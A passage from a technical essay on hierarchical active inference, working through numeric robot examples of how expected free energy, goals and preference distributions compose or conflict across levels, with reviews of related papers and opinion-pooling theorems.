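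This can reverse a choice. In the battery example, C gave "full", "half" and "empty" probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05. Suppose the upper model predicts the charger's condition and the lower model predicts the gauge reading from that condition. The old charger is always weak and leaves the battery half full. The new one is equally likely to be sound, which fills the battery, or faulty, which drains it.

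| | Old charger | New charger |
|---|---|---|
| Average G of the lower model | 1.386 | 1.676 |
| Mutual information of signal and reading | 0 | 0.693 |
| G of the whole | 1.386 | 0.983 |

An upper level that averages the lower scores favours the old charger, choosing the new one with probability 0.43. Scoring the whole model instead gives the new charger a probability of 0.60.

The average also depends on where the designer draws the boundary between the levels. If the charger's condition belongs to the lower model, the upper model's signal is just the choice of charger. That signal is certain under each policy, so the mutual information is zero and the lower model's score for the new charger is already 0.983. Moving the boundary therefore changes the robot's decision, even though the robot and its preferences stay the same.

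The score for the whole is not obviously the better guide. Once the charger's condition is given, the gauge provides no further information, so the averages in the table are exactly the average surprise under C. The first method therefore makes the same choice as a reward maximiser with ln C as its reward. A designer who wants a full battery, and has no use for learning whether the charger works, may prefer that choice. But averaging the levels' scores does not give the expected free energy of the whole, so it won't suit a designer who has deliberately chosen that objective.

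### Why only one of them composes

Smithe and Perin separate variational free energy into an energy, which is an average of negative log-probabilities, and an entropy. They show that energies compose by addition, while entropies need a chain rule that accounts for how the parts depend on each other. The same division explains why the average surprise under C, which is an energy, composes exactly in G, while the information gain, which is a difference between entropies, does not.

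Variational free energy also contains an entropy, but of a belief that the agent chooses. Tull and colleagues can require this belief to have independent parts, and Smithe and Perin can build it from conditional beliefs, one for each level. The distribution in G, however, is the model's forecast of what will happen. If a shared signal makes two outcomes correlated, the agent cannot remove the correlation by choosing a simpler belief, because that would change the forecast.

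The correction also cannot be assigned to one of the levels, because it depends on both. In the example with two signals, the mutual information is 0.693 if the signal is random and the lower model responds to it, and zero if the signal is fixed or the lower model ignores it.

Variational free energy composes, but the composition theorems assume that each part's factors are fixed. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* recovers expected free energy from variational free energy by adding epistemic priors, which depend on the belief the agent is computing, so the theorems do not apply to this reformulation. One of these priors weights an action by the exponential of the entropy of the future states it leads to. If an action leads to two perfectly matched states with two equally likely values each, their joint entropy is 0.693 and the weight is 2. Weighting the parts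 separately would give 2 × 2 = 4, so the prior for the whole is not the product of the priors for the parts.

The proof of the same theorem gives no procedure for finding the minimum, so *A Message Passing Realization of Expected Free Energy Minimization* (2025) describes an algorithm that passes messages around a factor graph, a network that links each variable to the factors containing it. The algorithm breaks the computation into local steps, but this does not prove that the G of a whole model is the sum of its parts' G.

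### What statistical games add

*Compositional Active Inference I* (Smithe, 2021) gives a more general way to compose scores, using statistical games. A statistical game consists of a model, a rule for inferring causes from the model's outputs, and a fitness function that scores how well the rule works in a given context. The context contains the prior passed to the model and the environment's response to the model's predictions.

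Smithe defines the score of two games joined in sequence as the sum of their separate scores, each computed in that game's context within the whole. He proves that this definition is consistent, meaning that the grouping of three games does not affect the result and that there is an identity game, which contributes zero. His examples use likelihoods, divergences from the exact posterior and variational free energy. None includes a preference distribution, and he leaves action to a later paper.

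But the fitness function can be any function of the context, so it could be an expected free energy. Applying the definition to the chargers suggests how to repair the sequential case. The upper game has no preferences, so it scores 0. The lower game receives the whole forecast of its input and treats the charger's condition as another hidden state, so it scores 0.983 for the new charger, and the two scores add up to the G of the whole.

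The repair works because the lower model's score depends on the full distribution over signals. A table with one score per signal is not enough, because the value of information depends on how likely the other signals are. The upper level therefore cannot reuse one set of lower-level scores for every policy.

For games side by side, Smithe warns that the sum may count some things twice if a game's fitness depends on what is happening alongside it. With expected free energy, for example, the sum would omit the two sensors' mutual information of 0.222 nats if each sensor's score ignored the other sensor, and would count it twice if each score included it. Smithe leaves joining correlated fitness functions to future work.

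### Carrying a preference up a level

A designer might translate the preference itself between levels instead of passing scores, so that an upper level that chooses rooms has a preference over rooms. How to translate it depends on whether C is an effect or a distribution.

An effect is easy to carry up. The agent composes it with the channel from the signal to the outcome:

e(z) = Σ P(o | z) C(o).

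If C gives "light" 0.9 and "dark" 0.1, the charging room has value 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 and the storeroom has value 0.18. These values are all the exact planner needs. A robot that expects to be in the charging room with probability 0.9 calculates 0.9 × 0.82 + 0.1 × 0.18 = 0.756, the same expected C as it would get from the readings. With more levels, the agent repeats this step, and the result is the same whether it uses the channels one by one or combines them first.

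An agent that uses the average surprise under C must carry up ln C instead. The average of ln C is −0.325 in the charging room and −2.083 in the storeroom, and these values reproduce the average surprise of every policy. The logarithm of the carried effect is −0.198 and −1.715 respectively, and these values do not reproduce the average surprise. Neither method carries up the information gain.

A distribution is harder to convert, because the channel maps rooms to readings and the preference has to be mapped from readings to rooms. The agent must invert the channel with Bayes' rule, which requires a prior over rooms. It then averages the resulting beliefs about the room, weighting the belief for each reading by that reading's probability under C.

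| Prior for the charging room | Resulting preference for the charging room |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.63 |
| 0.5 | 0.82 |
| 0.8 | 0.91 |

All three robots have the same preference for "light" and the same sensor, but the robot that least expects to be in the charging room ends up with the weakest preference for it. The agent's forecast now affects its goals, which active inference otherwise keeps separate. The translation also weakens the original preference. A robot that was in the charging room with exactly the preferred probability of 0.82 would read "light" with probability 0.756, not the 0.9 it started with.

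With several levels, Smithe's result in *Bayesian Updates Compose Optically* (2020) shows how to choose the priors. For a channel c from x to z, followed by a channel d from z to o, with a prior p on x,

inverse of (c then d), given p = inverse of d, given c(p), then inverse of c, given p.

Here c(p) is the distribution over z that the upper model predicts from p. Inverting each level separately therefore gives the same answer as inverting the whole model at once, if each level uses the prior implied by the levels above it.

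Suppose a quarter of the robot's shifts are for recharging. The robot is in the charging room with probability 0.8 on recharge shifts and is always in the storeroom on delivery shifts. The implied prior for the charging room is 0.2, so the preference for "light" becomes a preference of 0.63 for the charging room and then 0.65 for a recharge shift. Inverting the two levels together also gives 0.65. If the lower level used an even prior instead, the result would be 0.83. The carried effect is 0.69 for a recharge shift and 0.18 for a delivery shift whatever the robot expects, so it does not require the priors at the two levels to agree.

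Another limitation is that the theorem, as Smithe (2021) states it in *Polynomial Life*, determines the inverse only for outcomes that the prior makes possible. If the sensor were perfect and the robot were certain it would never be in the charging room, a "light" reading would have probability zero, and Bayes' rule would require dividing by zero. The robot could not translate its preference for "light" into a distribution over rooms, but the effect would still have the value 0.9 in the charging room and 0.1 in the storeroom.

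## How hierarchical agents pass goals between levels

Most working hierarchical agents send goals downwards. An upper level settles on something to achieve, and the lower level turns it into movements. Designers have connected the two in several ways. On a recharge shift, for example, the robot's upper level could affect the lower one in any of these ways:

| What the upper level sets | Effect on the robot |
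|---|---|
| The preference distribution, C | It prefers "light" until the shift ends |
| The prior over starting states or policies, D or E | It expects to start in the storeroom and to cross |
| An intended end state | It works back from the charging room to find a route |
| No preferences, because each level's are fixed | It prefers "light" on every shift, and the shift changes only its beliefs |

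Many models combine these. The choice affects what happens when the lower level cannot do what the upper level wants.

### Preferences set from above

In the deep temporal model that Friston and colleagues first published in 2017, the lower level's C can be a table with one column for each state of the upper level. *Simulating lesion-dependent functional recovery mechanisms* expresses this in a single equation, where each level's preferred outcomes are conditional on the state of the level above.

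The robot's table might give "light" a probability of 0.9 on recharge shifts and 0.1 on delivery shifts. If the upper level assigns 80% probability to this being a recharge shift, averaging the two columns with those weights gives "light" 0.74. The gap in log preference between "light" and "dark" falls from 2.20 nats to 1.05, so doubt about the shift weakens the goal.

The simulation of reading makes little use of this link. The simulated reader classifies sentences of four "words" as happy or sad. Each word is an arrangement of pictures in four quadrants. A bird next to a cat means "flee", a bird next to seeds means "feed", and a bird diagonally opposite seeds means "wait". The upper level infers which of six sentences it is reading and either moves to the next word or classifies the sentence. The lower level chooses which quadrant to look at.

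The reading agent's only preference is to avoid hearing that its verdict was wrong. This outcome has a log preference of −4, which makes it about 54 times less probable under C than any other. Friston and colleagues explain that goals usually belong only to the highest levels, so lower levels act purely to reduce uncertainty. Here the lower level doesn't prefer any picture, and it looks around until it is almost certain of the word and then stops.

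This arrangement handles failure well when the subgoal is to find something out. Suppose the three words are equally likely, which gives an uncertainty of 1.10 nats. Seeing the cat identifies "flee" immediately, but seeing seeds leaves "feed" and "wait" equally likely, with 0.69 nats of uncertainty. If the lower level had to stop there, it would send up that even split, and the upper level would remain uncertain about the sentence and could read on.

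A preference for "light" is harder to pass between levels because they exchange only beliefs about hidden states. If the robot cannot reach a lit room, the lower level sends the upper level the robot's location, but it would send the same message if the robot had planned to stay there.

Pezzulo, Rigoli and Friston (2018), in *Hierarchical Active Inference*, add a motivational hierarchy to the control hierarchy. The control hierarchy passes starting states and preferences down, and the motivational hierarchy sets the precision of these messages, which determines how much each one counts. If precision multiplies the log preferences, a precision of 0.5 turns the robot's 0.9 for "light" into 0.75, a precision of 2 turns it into 0.988, and a precision of 0 removes the preference. The motivational hierarchy can therefore weaken a goal without changing which outcome it favours.

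Pezzulo and colleagues directly consider conflict between levels. In their main example, influences from different levels affect a diner's choice of dessert. Hunger favours cake, the belief "I'm on a diet" favours an apple, and the diner's birthday may override the diet.

Their worked simulation, however, has only one level. A player has 16 trials to accept a low offer or wait for a high one, at the risk that the low offer will disappear. They suggest that the game could represent a low-level urge to grab food competing with a higher-level plan to call the waiter. The simulation shows how an agent can hold out for a better outcome, but it doesn't test whether precision can resolve a conflict between two levels. The player's confidence in its policies changes differently when the low offer disappears than when the player secures the high one. This difference might serve as a failure signal,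 which a hierarchical version could send to the level above.

### Planning back from an intended end state

If an agent has a hard preference for a distant place but plans only a few moves ahead, every place it can reach looks equally bad. Inductive planning solves this by working backwards from the intended end state. Rangarajan and Rao (2026), in *Hierarchical Active Inference using Successor Representations*, describe how the method merges the transition tables for the separate actions into one table of plausible moves, then applies a form of backward induction.

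In a corridor of five cells with the goal in the fifth, each cell's cost is the number of moves from it to the goal. An agent in the first cell that plans only one move ahead can now predict that moving forward will lower the cost from 4 to 3.

Van de Maele, Verbelen and colleagues (2026), in *Schema-based active inference supports rapid generalization of experience*, use this method for the lower level of their agent. They define the inductive cost as the average surprise of the predicted states under a preference for the intended state, and add it to the usual expected free energy. The cost amounts to a soft preference that falls with distance from the goal. Because the cost is an average surprise with no entropy term, it avoids the corrections that expected free energy needs when models are joined.

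Their main task comes from a rodent study by El-Gaby and colleagues. An animal earns rewards by visiting four places, A, B, C and D, in a repeating cycle. The places change with each new block of trials, but the cycle stays the same. The model's upper level represents the cycle, which the paper calls a schema, and has one action, "move to the next goal". The lower level represents the layout of the 105-location maze but not the task.

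A table called the grounding likelihood connects the two levels. For each abstract goal, it gives the probability that the reward is at each location. When the upper level selects a move to B, the entries for B become preferences over locations.

### One goal through two levels

A small example shows the steps. Suppose the robot works in a row of three rooms, where it alternates between picking up parcels and dropping them off. It has been rewarded once for a pick-up in room 1 and once for a drop-off in room 3. Starting every count at 1 and adding 1 for each reward gives this table:

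| Upper-level goal | Room 1 | Room 2 | Room 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Drop off | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The model turns a row into probabilities by multiplying the counts by a precision and applying the softmax function. At a precision of 3, the row for "pick up" becomes (0.909, 0.045, 0.045) and the row for "drop off" becomes (0.045, 0.045, 0.909).

The robot has just picked up a parcel in room 1. Its upper level is still learning the cycle, and predicts the following for "move to the next goal":

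| Next goal | After a pick-up | After a drop-off |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Drop off | 0.9 | 0.1 |

The first column gives the weights for the two rows of the grounding table. The lower level's preferences over the three rooms are therefore

0.1 × (0.909, 0.045, 0.045) + 0.9 × (0.045, 0.045, 0.909) = (0.132, 0.045, 0.823).

The robot samples one room from this distribution, say room 3. The upper level's soft preference becomes a hard goal for the lower level, which has no record of the 18% chance that the robot would have sampled another room.

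Planning backwards from room 3 gives the three rooms costs of 2, 1 and 0. If the robot can stay or move right, and everything else is equal, it moves right with probability 0.73 at a precision of 1. It reaches room 2, finds no reward and continues to room 3.

If it earns a reward there, the upper level switches its current state to "drop off" and can select the next goal. The count for dropping off in room 3 also increases by 1, raising that room's probability in the "drop off" row to 0.995.

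If there is no reward in room 3, the robot samples a goal again, because it has reached the last one. The model weakens the link between "drop off" and room 3 by sharing 0.05 among the counts for the other rooms. The probability for room 3 falls only from 0.912 to 0.906, so the robot will probably choose the same room again. (The figure was 0.912 and not 0.909 because of the unrewarded visit to room 2.) The drop-off is still the next task at the upper level, which receives observations only when there is a reward.

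In the full maze, the model would divide the 0.05 among 104 other locations. By this rule, canceling one misleading reward would take about 2,000 unrewarded visits. Van de Maele and colleagues reset the table at the start of each block, so the agents never had to unlearn an old location.

A locked door would be a worse problem, because the agent picks a new goal only when it reaches the current one or encounters a reward, and the paper describes no time limit. A robot that could not enter room 3 would keep trying. Meanwhile, each unrewarded step in room 2 would add to the counts for the other two rooms. If the robot started from the original table, ten such steps would raise the probability for room 3 from 0.909 to 0.932. This increase is reasonable as an inference about where the reward is, but it makes an unreachable room look like a better goal.

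If the lower level learned that the door was locked, it could detect the problem, because no chain of moves would lead from room 2 to room 3 anymore. It would still need a way to signal the upper level to choose something else.

### Results on the four-goal task

Van de Maele and colleagues tested their agents on 40 blocks of 10,000 steps each. Every agent had the same trained lower level, so differences between agents came from how the upper level chose and translated goals.

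| Upper level | Result |
|---|---|
| Schema learned beforehand from one block | near-optimal, including on the 39 new blocks |
| Schema learned during the task | near-optimal |
| No schema, trained on 20 blocks | better than random, but limited success on new blocks |
| No schema, trained on all 40 blocks | average performance equal to the schema agents, but failed to converge on 3 blocks |
| Random subgoals | the baseline |

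This is good evidence that separating the order of the goals from their locations helps an agent reuse what it has learned. The agent without a schema needed training on every block to do as well on average.

A second task used the cycle A, B, C, B, with both visits to B at the same location. After a reward at B, the agent must remember whether it came from A or C. Agents with a single upper-level state for B performed poorly, while agents with two copies of that state performed nearly optimally. A location therefore does not always identify a goal, because the agent may also need to know which step of the task it is on.

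Another version handles failed translations better by keeping several grounding tables and inferring which one applies. If the selected table fits recent observations too poorly, with an expected log-likelihood below −5, the agent adds a new table. In experiments that repeated some blocks, this agent learned faster than one that had to relearn its only table every time.

Persistent surprise can thus change where the agent looks for B, but not its belief that B comes next. The model has only one schema and, as the paper acknowledges, cannot address competition between schemas. The experiments measure performance and include no case in which the two levels have different goals.

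### Choosing among stored routes

Rangarajan and Rao build the upper level from the lower one. Their agent first explores and learns a successor matrix. Each entry in the matrix is the number of times the agent expects to visit one place after starting from another, with later visits counting for less. The agent then groups places with similar entries into larger regions, which often correspond to rooms. The researchers choose the number of regions in advance.

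When the agent crosses from one region into another while exploring, it marks the place where it arrives as a bottleneck. It then uses lower-level planning to find a route to that bottleneck from every place in the first region and stores the result as a single macro action. Later, the upper level chooses a macro action and the agent follows the stored route. The bottleneck was an intended end state during learning, but the upper level no longer needs to send a preference distribution when it selects the route. In the region that contains the goal, the agent uses ordinary lower-level planning.

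For this to work, the lower level must first pass information about the final goal to the higher level. The model scores each region by adding the one-step scores of all the places in it, then combines these totals with a successor matrix for the regions. When the agent can see its location, the scores are just rewards.

The sum depends on a region's size as well as the route through it. If every place scores −0.1, an ordinary region with 20 places scores −2 and one with five scores −0.5, even if the agent would cross five places in either. The upper level may therefore avoid a large region because it contains more places, even when crossing it takes no longer.

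The agents did well in tests. In a winding 9 × 9 grid, the hierarchical agent reached the goal consistently after about 750 training episodes, while the flat agent, which had no upper level, still failed after several thousand. A Q-learning agent came between the two. The researchers also counted planning decisions in continuous tasks, after dividing positions into discrete bins:

| Task | Hierarchical agent | Flat agent |
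|---|---|---|
| Mountain car | 8 | 105 |
| U-shaped maze | 4 | 135 |
| Medium maze | 5 | 839 |
| Large maze | 6 | failed within 20,000 steps |

These figures exaggerate the difference in behaviour, because one upper-level decision can start a long series of moves. In the U-shaped maze, the trained hierarchical agent still needed about 150 lower-level steps to reach the goal. The failure in the large maze is more informative. With a discount factor of 0.95, a goal 12 steps away keeps 54% of its value, but one 150 steps away keeps only 0.05%. The flat agent's estimates were almost the same everywhere, so the agent could not use them to choose a direction. A bottleneck avoids this problem because it is much closer than the final goal.

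The learned structure also remains useful when the goal moves. The agent recalculates the preferences at both levels but keeps its regions and routes. The hierarchical agent reached all 16 goals across the three mazes, and the flat agent reached seven.

Another test put heavy sensor noise in one room on the shortest route. Once the noise passed a threshold, the agent took a longer route through two quieter rooms. The conflict was between avoiding ambiguity and saving steps, which the upper level had already combined into one score. The two levels didn't have separate goals, because both sets of preferences came from the same task.

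The hierarchy can fail if the observations are too inaccurate. In the winding grid, the agent still formed sensible regions when 20% of its location readings were wrong. At 80%, the regions broke into disconnected pieces, and the agent got stuck near walls or looped at the boundaries. The upper level receives the agent's estimated region, but Rangarajan and Rao describe no signal that a macro action has failed. If the estimate and the scores stay the same, the upper level will choose the same action again.

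### Sending priors instead of preferences

An upper level can also influence behaviour by changing what the lower level expects. In *Meta-control of the exploration-exploitation dilemma emerges from probabilistic inference*, an upper-level state constrains the lower level's prior beliefs about policies, states or transitions. A recharge shift could then give the robot a habit of crossing with probability 0.9 without changing its preference for "light".

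This works if the robot starts in the storeroom, but the habit still favors crossing after the robot reaches the charging room. If the robot is certain it is in the charging room, G is 0.325 for staying and 2.083 for crossing, but with the new habit the robot would still leave with probability 0.61. A habit prior is therefore a poor substitute for a goal unless the upper level also tracks where the robot is.

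*Renormalising Generative Models for Active Inference* (Zaghw, Pashea and colleagues, 2026) describes a hierarchy that sends down priors over both states and paths. A path specifies how a state will change. Some paths are actions, while others are background processes that the agent cannot control. Each upper-level "parent" state predicts the first state and first path of a lower-level "child" episode. The hierarchy is called "renormalising" because the method builds it by grouping related variables, treating recurring patterns as single states, and repeating the process at the next level.

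The child multiplies the parent's prior by its own and normalises the result. For example, if the child's prior probability of the robot crossing is 0.4 and the parent's is 0.9, the products for crossing and staying are 0.36 and 0.06, so the combined prior probability of crossing is 0.86. For actions the agent can control, planning also favours paths with low expected free energy. The preferred outcomes used to calculate expected free energy are fixed, so the parent changes what the child expects in an episode but not which outcomes the child prefers.

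If events contradict the parent's prediction, the child sends its revised beliefs upwards as uncertain evidence. This evidence signals the failure but may understate it. Suppose the parent assigns probability 0.9 to this being a recharge shift. It predicts that the robot will start in the charging room with probability 0.9 on a recharge shift and 0.1 on a delivery shift. The robot has no local prior favouring either room and observes "dark".

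Exact Bayesian inference lowers the probability of a recharge shift to 0.66. In the hierarchy, the child first combines the reading with the parent's prediction and assigns a probability of 0.34 to the robot being in the charging room. If the parent scores this belief by its average probability under each shift, the parent's probability of a recharge shift falls only to 0.84. The child's belief already includes the parent's prediction, so the parent receives weaker evidence that it was wrong.

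Preferences can affect learning in this model too. Zaghw and colleagues explain that the agent may partly reject a valid update to its observation model if the update makes preferred outcomes look less likely. Suppose the robot has recorded five "light" readings and five "dark" ones in a room, and prefers "light" with probability 0.9. Suppose also that this room is the only state in the model, so there is no information term. If the precision of the learning decision is 10, a new "light" reading adds 0.73 to its count, but a new "dark" reading adds only 0.27. The robot would therefore be slow to learn that the room does not provide what it prefers. In larger models, the value of an informative observation can counteract this bias.

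Zaghw and colleagues provide a Python version of existing MATLAB code and report that it passed all their checks against the original. Their demonstrations include a drone that explores a three-dimensional scene and a simplified Pong-like game learned from pixels. The checks show that the translation is faithful, but they don't measure whether the method performs better than others. Zaghw and colleagues leave comparisons with task-specific baselines for future work, and they do not test conflicts between a parent's prediction and a child's preferences.

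### Subgoals in hierarchical reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning researchers have used similar hierarchies for decades. In feudal reinforcement learning, which Peter Dayan and Geoffrey Hinton introduced in 1992, an upper level sets tasks and rewards the lower level for completing them. In 1999, Richard Sutton, Doina Precup and Satinder Singh published the options framework, which gives an agent extended actions called options. Each option has a policy, a set of states where it can begin and a rule for when it ends. Rangarajan and Rao acknowledge this work, and their macro actions closely resemble options.

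Designers can use the stopping rule to handle an unreachable subgoal. For example, an option can end after a fixed number of steps, and the upper level can learn from the low reward that the option was a bad choice. An active inference designer could add the same rule to the schema-based agent, so the robot with the locked door would eventually try another room.

Active inference adds a way to express uncertainty about the subgoal and gives the lower level a reason to seek information while pursuing it. The experiments do not show how much these features help compared with existing hierarchies. Rangarajan and Rao compare their agent with flat active inference and ordinary Q-learning, while Van de Maele and colleagues compare theirs with other active inference agents and random subgoals. Neither comparison includes an agent that learns with options.

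## When preferences at several levels agree with one another

A hierarchical agent may have separate preference distributions at its upper and lower levels, and its designer may have written them for different purposes. The preferences of several parts are coherent if they can all be derived from a single joint distribution over all the parts' outcomes, either by summing over the other parts' outcomes or by conditioning on another part's outcome. In the string diagrams of Tull and colleagues, the joint distribution is a box with one output wire per part, and discarding all but one part's wire leaves that part's preferences.

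Preferences can be coherent even if the robot can't achieve them together. Suppose its upper level prefers the storeroom with probability 0.9 and its lower level prefers "light" with probability 0.9. These are coherent because a joint distribution could give "light in the storeroom" a probability of 0.81. But the storeroom is usually dark, and a robot that spends 90% of its time there reads "light" only 18% of the time, so the preferences aren't feasible.

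Preferences must be coherent to be feasible. If a policy satisfied every part exactly, its distribution of outcomes would be the joint distribution that coherence requires. If preferences are incoherent, then, every policy leaves some risk in at least one part, in any environment.

### Setting the lower preference for each upper outcome

Designers can guarantee coherence by making the lower level's preferences conditional on the upper level's outcome. Let z be the upper outcome and o the lower one. Any distribution C(z), multiplied by any set of conditional distributions C(o|z), gives a valid joint distribution. Taking the logarithm of both products splits the risk exactly:

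D(Q(z, o)‖C(z, o)) = D(Q(z)‖C(z)) + Σ Q(z) D(Q(o|z)‖C(o|z)).

This is the chain rule for divergence. The first term is the upper level's risk. The second is the lower level's average risk, weighted by how likely each upper outcome is under the policy, not by how much the agent prefers it.

Suppose the upper level chooses the robot's shifts and assigns a preferred probability of 0.25 to "recharge" and 0.75 to "deliver". The lower level assigns "light" a preferred probability of 0.9 on recharge shifts and 0.1 on delivery shifts. One plan splits the shifts evenly and produces "light" with probability 0.82 on recharge shifts and 0.18 on delivery shifts. The upper level's risk is 0.144 nats, and the lower level's is 0.029 nats on either kind of shift. Their sum, 0.173 nats, equals the risk calculated from the four combinations of shift and reading.

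In the earlier calculation, expected free energy did not add up across levels because the upper signal was hidden and the agent had no preference about it. Here the agent observes the shift and has a preference about it. The preference table in the deep temporal model has the same conditional form.

The conditional preference, however, requires the lower level to receive the upper outcome. If the designer gave the lower level only an overall preference for "light", the joint distribution would imply a probability of 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.3. Suppose a second plan reversed the readings of the plan above, producing "light" mostly on delivery shifts. Both plans produce "light" half the time, so both would have a lower-level risk of 0.087 under this overall preference. Under the conditional preference, the reversed plan's lower-level risk would be 1.436.

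### A goal that no part contains

A preference about how two outcomes are related can disappear when a designer divides it between parts. Suppose a robot carries a tray with two grippers, each either raised or lowered. The tray stays level if they match, so C gives a probability of 0.45 to both raised, 0.45 to both lowered, and 0.05 to each of the tilted positions. If the designer derives each gripper's preference by summing over the other gripper's positions, each gets 0.5 for raised and 0.5 for lowered, and the preference for matching is lost.

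| Policy | Risk under the joint preference | Sum of the grippers' separate risks |
|---|---|---|
| Both raised for certain | 0.799 | 1.386 |
| One coin sets both the same way | 0.105 | 0 |
| Each gripper has its own coin | 0.511 | 0 |
| One coin sets them opposite ways | 2.303 | 0 |

The separate scores rank a policy that always tilts the tray above one that always keeps it level, because the level policy never lowers either gripper.

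The grippers' separate preferences are coherent. According to *Functional Analysis* (2021), if a problem specifies only the distribution of each variable, the product of those distributions is always a valid joint distribution. But many other joint distributions also fit, including one in which the grippers always match and one in which they never do. Coherence therefore doesn't guarantee that the separate preferences preserve what the designer wanted.

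This matters for models that score each kind of observation separately. In the renormalising models of Zaghw and colleagues, the agent calculates the risk of each observation channel against that channel's preferred distribution, then adds the risks. To get such an agent to keep the tray level, a designer could add a channel with the values "level" and "tilted" and put the preference there. Alternatively, the designer could use a conditional preference that assigns probability 0.9 to the second gripper matching the first. The chain rule then recovers the joint risk exactly.

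### Preferences with no joint distribution

Suppose three carts use a warehouse with two lanes, and the designer wants each pair of carts to be in different lanes. For each pair, the designer writes a preference that gives probability 0.5 to each of the two arrangements that separate them. The three preferences agree wherever they overlap, because each gives both of its carts an even preference between the lanes. But no joint distribution has all three as its marginals, because two of the three carts must always share a lane.

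*Specker's Parable of the Over-protective Seer* (2010) analyses a story with the same structure. A suitor must pick two of three boxes that are both empty or both full, but whichever two he opens, one holds a gem and the other doesn't. Ordinary boxes could behave this way only if the seer moved the gems between openings.

Softer preferences can remove the contradiction. In any arrangement, at most two of the three pairs are apart, so the three probabilities of being apart can sum to at most 2. If they are equal, none can exceed 2/3. An inequality derived by Suppes and Zanotti, and presented in *Against identification of contextuality with violation of the Bell inequalities* (2021), gives the same limit. If three variables coded as +1 or −1, each with an average of zero, have a joint distribution, their three pairwise correlations must sum to at least −1. Two carts that are apart with probability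 p have a correlation of 1 − 2p, so if p is the same for all three pairs, it can be at most 2/3.

A designer who wants each pair apart with probability 0.9 therefore has incoherent preferences. The carts do best by choosing with equal probability among the six arrangements that don't put all three in one lane. Each pair then has a risk of 0.201 nats, and no policy can bring the total below 0.604.

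#### Trees and loops

In 1962, Vorob'ev worked out which patterns of overlap guarantee a joint distribution for any preferences that agree wherever two parts overlap. His question came from game theory, according to *On monogamy of non-locality and macroscopic averages* (2014). Atserias and Kolaitis give a general version of his theorem in *Consistency, Acyclicity, and Positive Semirings* (2020). The guarantee holds if the overlaps are tree-like. Otherwise, some preferences agree on every overlap but have no joint distribution.

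The parts are tree-like if the designer can list them in an order where whatever each new part shares with all the earlier ones lies inside a single earlier part. Preferences over carts 1 and 2, carts 2 and 3, and carts 3 and 4 meet this condition. They would not if the last pair were carts 3 and 1, because that pair shares cart 3 with one earlier pair and cart 1 with another.

In a tree, the designer can build the joint distribution one part at a time. For the first two pairs in the chain it is

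C(x₁, x₂) × C(x₂, x₃) / C(x₂).

This draws lanes for carts 1 and 2 from their shared preference, then draws a lane for cart 3 from the second preference, given cart 2's lane. Atserias and Kolaitis show that the resulting joint distribution has the highest entropy of all those that match both preferences, so it relates carts 1 and 3 only through cart 2. When the preferences form a loop, the last one concerns two carts that the earlier steps have already related. If cart 2 is always apart from both cart 1 and cart 3, then carts 1 and 3 always share a lane, and a preference for separating them can't be satisfied.

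A loop doesn't always cause a conflict. If carts 1 and 3 were supposed to share a lane, the three pairwise preferences would be coherent. The designer can also rule out a conflict by writing one preference over all three carts, because pairwise preferences that agree with it must be coherent. With four carts, preferences over every group of three don't guarantee coherence. *Possibilistic collapse and extremality of simplicial distributions* (2026) notes that patterns like this, which cover every group except the whole, were pivotal in Vorob'ev's proof.

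Hierarchies tend to have tree-like links. In the models of Zaghw and colleagues, each lower-level state or path receives its prior from only one parent group, and groups depend on one another only through a higher level. These links carry expectations rather than preferences, but preferences that followed the same tree would be coherent as long as each level agreed with the levels next to it.

A tree of levels can become a loop when preferences extend over time. Suppose an upper and a lower level each have two possible values at two successive steps. The upper level should keep the same value, the lower level should match it at both steps, and the lower level should change between the steps. Each of these four preferences makes sense alone, and they can agree about each outcome taken separately, but they can't all be satisfied together. Physicists call this pattern a Popescu–Rohrlich box,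 and Atserias and Kolaitis obtain it as a special case of their construction. A designer who gives each level its own preferences about how its outcomes should change over time could therefore create a conflict that isn't visible in a diagram of the levels.

### Combining preferences that disagree

Often the conflict is simply that two parts have different preferences about the same outcome. No joint distribution can match both, so the designer needs a rule for combining them.

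Suppose the robot can end its day in one of three rooms. One part has the preferences C₁ = (0.90, 0.09, 0.01) and another has C₂ = (0.01, 0.09, 0.90). The designer could multiply the two probabilities for each room and normalise the results. Since log preferences correspond to rewards, this is the same as adding the parts' rewards. The designer could instead average the two probabilities, or take their geometric mean (the square root of their product) and normalise.

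Rooms 1 and 2 form the east wing, and an upper level might distinguish only between wings. It can get a combined preference for the east wing either by combining the preferences over rooms and then merging rooms 1 and 2, or by merging the rooms first and then combining the preferences.

| Rule | Combined preference over rooms | East wing, combining first | East wing, merging first |
|---|---|---|---|
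| Product | 0.345, 0.310, 0.345 | 0.655 | 0.917 |
| Geometric mean | 0.339, 0.322, 0.339 | 0.661 | 0.768 |
| Average | 0.455, 0.090, 0.455 | 0.545 | 0.545 |

Under the average, the robot should end up in one of the end rooms, while under the product, room 2 in the middle is nearly as good. Only the average gives the same answer whether the rooms are merged before or after the preferences are combined. Merging first changes the product because it hides that the two parts prefer different rooms in the east wing.

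Averaging fails a different test, because the result depends on whether an option is removed before or after the preferences are combined. Suppose room 3 closes for repairs, so the designer sets its probability to zero and renormalises. If the parts average their preferences and then drop room 3, the preference for room 1 is 0.835. If each part drops room 3 before they average, it is 0.505. The second part gave rooms 1 and 2 only 0.10 between them, and renormalising first scales this up to 1, which gives that part's preference between the two rooms full weight in the average. In either order, the preference for room 1 is 0.526 with the product and 0.513 with the geometric mean.

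#### The pooling theorems

Statisticians have studied the same problem for the opinions of experts, where they call it opinion pooling. *Some Problems for Convex Bayesians* (2013) reports that McConway, in 1981, counted it in favour of averaging that, with fixed weights, merging and averaging can happen in either order. Four requirements matter here:

- **Unanimity:** if all parts have the same distribution, the combination is that distribution.
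- **Marginalisation:** merging outcomes before or after combining gives the same result.
- **External Bayesianity:** multiplying every part's distribution by the same set of weights and renormalising gives the same result before or after combining. Closing a room is the case where one weight is zero and the others are equal.
- **Non-dictatorship:** the combination doesn't simply copy one part every time.

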